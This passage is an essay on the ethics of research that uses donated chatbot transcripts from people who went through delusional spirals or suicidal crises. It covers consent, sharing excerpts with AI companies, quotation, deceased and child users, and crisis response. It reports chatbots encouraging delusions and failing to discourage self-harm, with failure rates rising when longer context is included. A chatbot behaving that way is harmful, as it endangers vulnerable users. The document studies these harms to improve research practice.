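| Material | 391,562 messages from 19 people | 390,447 messages from 19 people | 589 excerpts from 18 people | 185 survey accounts |
| Same logs? | The original study | Almost certainly | Yes | No |
| Purpose | Describe the conversations | Model how delusions build up | Test chatbots | Find early signs of harm |
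| What outsiders can get | Labels, and quotations in the paper | Labels only, on publication | Excerpts, under an agreement | Coded answers, on request |

Whether the original consent covers these uses depends on what people expected. The survey asked for volunteers for research into how chatbots treat users and might accidentally harm them. The group's recruitment site, SPIRALS, asks for transcripts "so we can understand risks and improve safety". The model of how delusions build up fits that description well because it addresses the same question and releases no text.

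DelusionEval also fits the stated purpose, but it required the team to send excerpts to models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The first study had already used a Google model to label every message. Someone who blames AI companies for a breakdown might agree to let a university read their chats but object to having them sent to those companies' models.

The researchers took more care over what they gave to other academics. They removed identifiers with software, and eight of them then checked the excerpts by hand. They withheld longer excerpts because reliable de-identification was "infeasible". Those longer excerpts produced one of the paper's most important results. When the team added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The team had to send this longer text to a commercial model too, apparently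 after only the software had cleaned it.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the shorter excerpts are released. Its limitations section says the team does not release the evaluation data, but its ethics statement describes a release under an agreement. The ethics statement is correct, since the dataset's Hugging Face page offers 725 excerpts to people who accept Stanford University's *DelusionEval Controlled Data Use Agreement* (2026). The agreement allows only non-commercial research. It prohibits redistribution, attempts to identify participants, and linking the excerpts to public information in ways that make identification more likely. But it does not require recipients to delete a chat if its donor withdraws.

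The consent behind the 185 accounts is less clear. In their methods section, Morrin and colleagues describe ethics approval and a contract that limited the data to this one non-commercial study, but they don't mention consent to research. They call the accounts a non-research dataset. Of the accounts written about somebody else, three came from ex-partners and five mentioned a loss of child custody. A parent in a custody dispute could be badly hurt if an ex-partner's version of their illness became public. The team received no contact details and keeps the written answers private, which seems adequate for a study that publishes only counts.

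A better consent form would let people decide separately whether researchers may analyse their chats, send them to AI companies, quote them or share excerpts with other teams. The information sheet for Microsoft's *Designing appropriate crisis management strategies for AI* covers several uses of data in a single agreement. It names the outside organisations that will receive de-identified survey answers and gives them two years' access. But it also lets Microsoft use participants' data for future studies or to improve its products.

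### Press coverage and quotation

Removing names protects people less if newspapers have already told their stories. Some of the 19 participants had given their chats to journalists, and journalists had referred some participants to the researchers. This helped Moore and colleagues confirm that the events in the chats had happened. But their paper also summarises each participant's log and quotes users' messages word for word, including some about suicide, violence and sex.

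A reader who recognises one of these stories could learn things that the person never told a reporter. For example, someone who spoke publicly about believing in a false mathematical discovery has not agreed to reveal sexual roleplay in the same log. The data-use agreement prohibits this kind of linking, but it binds only people who request the excerpts, and anyone can read the paper.

Interviews add further details. Moore and colleagues report that they interviewed many of the same participants, probably for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026). A team that both interviews people and studies their transcripts should read its papers side by side before publishing, because a job mentioned in one and a hospital stay in another may together identify someone.

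Researchers have a good reason to quote, because readers cannot judge from a paraphrase whether a chatbot encouraged a delusion. They can often quote the chatbot and paraphrase the user, if the chatbot's reply does not repeat the user's story. If the user's exact words matter, they should show the user the passage and ask permission to quote it. Researchers cannot tell from a general consent form signed months earlier whether the user would be proud to have their words used to warn others or ashamed of what they wrote while ill.

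### Users who have died

One of the 19 logs ends in the user's suicide, and Moore and colleagues mention that family members shared some of the logs. Mehta and colleagues write that all participants gave informed consent. If both teams used the same logs, this probably means that everyone who supplied a log consented. It cannot mean that every user did, because someone else must have supplied the log of the user who died.

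The law leaves researchers largely free to use a dead user's chat. The GDPR does not protect the dead, although member states can add their own rules. Denmark extends protection for ten years after death, and France lets people leave instructions about their data. American research rules cover only living people. But the chat may contain personal data about living relatives. Heirs also normally inherit the copyright in the prompts, which lasts for 70 years after death, so they may be able to stop a researcher from publishing the text even if they have no privacy claim.

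In 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the parents of a 15-year-old girl who was killed by a train had inherited her contract with Facebook and could access her account. They wanted to read her messages to find out whether she had killed herself. A similar ruling about a chatbot would let parents obtain a dead child's chats and donate them to researchers, but it would not show that the child would have wanted this.

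When a user has died, relatives seem the best people to ask for consent, as they usually knew the user and will have to live with what researchers publish. They may want to warn other families or hold a company to account. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, quoted his ChatGPT conversations in their lawsuit against OpenAI. But relatives can also have reasons to hide things, or to reveal things the user would not have shared, and a chat may contain complaints about them. Researchers should therefore ask what the user would have wanted as well as what the family wants. If close relatives disagree, researchers can still analyse the chat in confidence, but should not quote it.

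### Children

Moore and colleagues cite a survey in which 52% of American teenagers reported regularly using AI for companionship, so research on companion chatbots that leaves out children will miss a lot. The rules on who can consent for children differ by purpose. Under the GDPR, a child can consent to an online service's use of their data from age 16, or from as young as 13 if national law allows it, but the age at which a child can join a study depends on other national rules.

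American rules for research funded by the health department generally require a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's assent, which must be a positive agreement and not just a failure to object. An ethics committee can waive parental permission if it would not protect the child, as in research on abuse, provided that other safeguards are in place. But under the exemption for secondary research, a university could study a 14-year-old's chats without asking the child or a parent, as long as it recorded nothing that identified the child.

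Asking a parent for permission can put a child at risk. Global Action Plan, a campaign group, tells under-18s who want to take its chatbot survey, *Safer Socials*, to have a parent answer for them or email permission. This is a sensible check for most children, but a boy who has told a chatbot that he is gay, or that his father hits him, may be unable to ask. Morrin and colleagues analysed 13 accounts about under-18s. Twelve came from the young people themselves, and some of them might not have taken part if they had needed a parent's permission. Parents who give permission should not be allowed to read the chats.

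Researchers who still hold a child's identifiable chats when the child turns 18 should ask for their agreement again, since an adult may feel very differently about what they typed at 14.

In many datasets, researchers don't know which users are children. Providers can exclude accounts by the user's stated or estimated age, but WildChat's users had no accounts, so researchers have to infer their ages from clues in the text, such as a mention of homework. These clues can mislead, because teachers and parents write about homework too.

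Suppose 5% of 100,000 chats come from children, and a filter catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the adults' chats. It would remove 4,500 children's chats and 4,750 adults' chats, and leave 500 children's chats. The children it missed would probably be those who write most like adults. Such a filter is still worth using before a public release, but the publisher should not claim that the remaining chats are all from adults.

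The publisher should not keep the filter's guesses about age either. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advise online platforms against permanently storing users' estimated ages when their only basis for doing so is their duty to protect minors. The same caution makes sense for chat datasets, since an "under 18" label would help anyone who wanted to find children's conversations.

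### Suicidal messages found months later

In a live study, researchers can respond to a crisis while it is happening. In *Collective Voice*, Choi, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked 26 women with eating disorders to use two chatbots for ten days each. All had explicitly consented to having their chats analyzed. Two researchers read the conversations every day and were ready to step in if a chatbot produced anything life-threatening, which never happened.

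Researchers who receive donated chats may find a suicidal message months after someone wrote it. The law varies, and clinicians or people required to report child abuse may have specific duties. Even without a legal duty, a researcher who could easily check on someone in danger should do so. A message written two years ago reveals little about how its author is now, but one from the week before the donation may call for a response that day. Teams should therefore check the newest messages when a donation arrives, before the main analysis.

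Researchers should not act on a model's labels alone. Two members of Moore and colleagues' team read all 81 messages that the model had marked as suicidal and rejected the label for 12. They also rejected 51 of the 133 labels for violent thoughts. Sending the police to someone because of such a label could do great harm, particularly to a person who already believes they are being watched, as three of the study's 19 users did. A careful question from a clinician is much safer. A 2014 review by Dazzi and colleagues found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people whom researchers had asked about suicide.

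De-identification makes it harder to help someone whose transcript suggests they are in danger. If the Human Line Project has removed the names, only the Project can contact the person, and only if it has kept a way to match people to their logs. An American study could also lose its exemption for secondary research if it contacts the person. The DelusionEval agreement prohibits contact, and it requires reports of privacy incidents but not of people in danger. Whoever supplies the chats should therefore tell researchers whom to alert. Donors should know in advance what would lead someone to contact them, and that nobody monitors their uploads around the clock.

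### The people who read the chats

Reading such material can harm researchers and annotators as well. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by content moderators who said their work had damaged their mental health. In 2023, Time reported that Kenyan workers had labelled descriptions of abuse and suicide for OpenAI for less than $2 an hour, and that some found the work traumatic.

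Moore and colleagues' annotators were all co-authors, so they had more control over their work than contractors normally do, and the team included a psychiatrist. They also had less to read because a model labeled most of the messages. But the team still reviewed every transcript by hand, and relying on the model for the messages about suicide would have been irresponsible. A larger project should limit how long anyone reads this material, let people decline particular chats without losing pay, and give hired annotators the same access to support as staff.

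### Safeguards for vulnerable users

The timing of consent usually gets too little attention. Morrin and colleagues found that symptoms had lasted a median of four months in the 84 accounts that gave a duration, and more than nine months in about a quarter of them. A team could accept a donated transcript for its own analysis, then ask for consent again several months later before sharing any text with outsiders. If the person did not reply, the team would keep the text but not share it.

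An organisation like the Human Line Project is well placed to send that second request, because it can stay in contact with donors without giving their names to the researchers. If each log had a code, the organisation could also pass on withdrawals and warnings. Someone outside both the research team and the support group should be available to answer donors' questions. A patients' organisation can advise on who is likely to struggle with the decision.

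Access should become stricter as the text gets longer. Short excerpts can go to approved researchers after a manual check, but full logs should stay with the team that collected them. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful conversations with independent researchers, but their experience with DelusionEval suggests that nobody can reliably anonymise the long ones. A provider could instead keep the chats on its own servers, as Anthropic did in its pilot with outside researchers.

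None of these studies measured what participants later thought of their decision to share their chats. The Stanford group has already interviewed many of the people whose logs it holds, so it could ask them whether they expected their conversations to become a test for chatbots and whether they would agree to it again.
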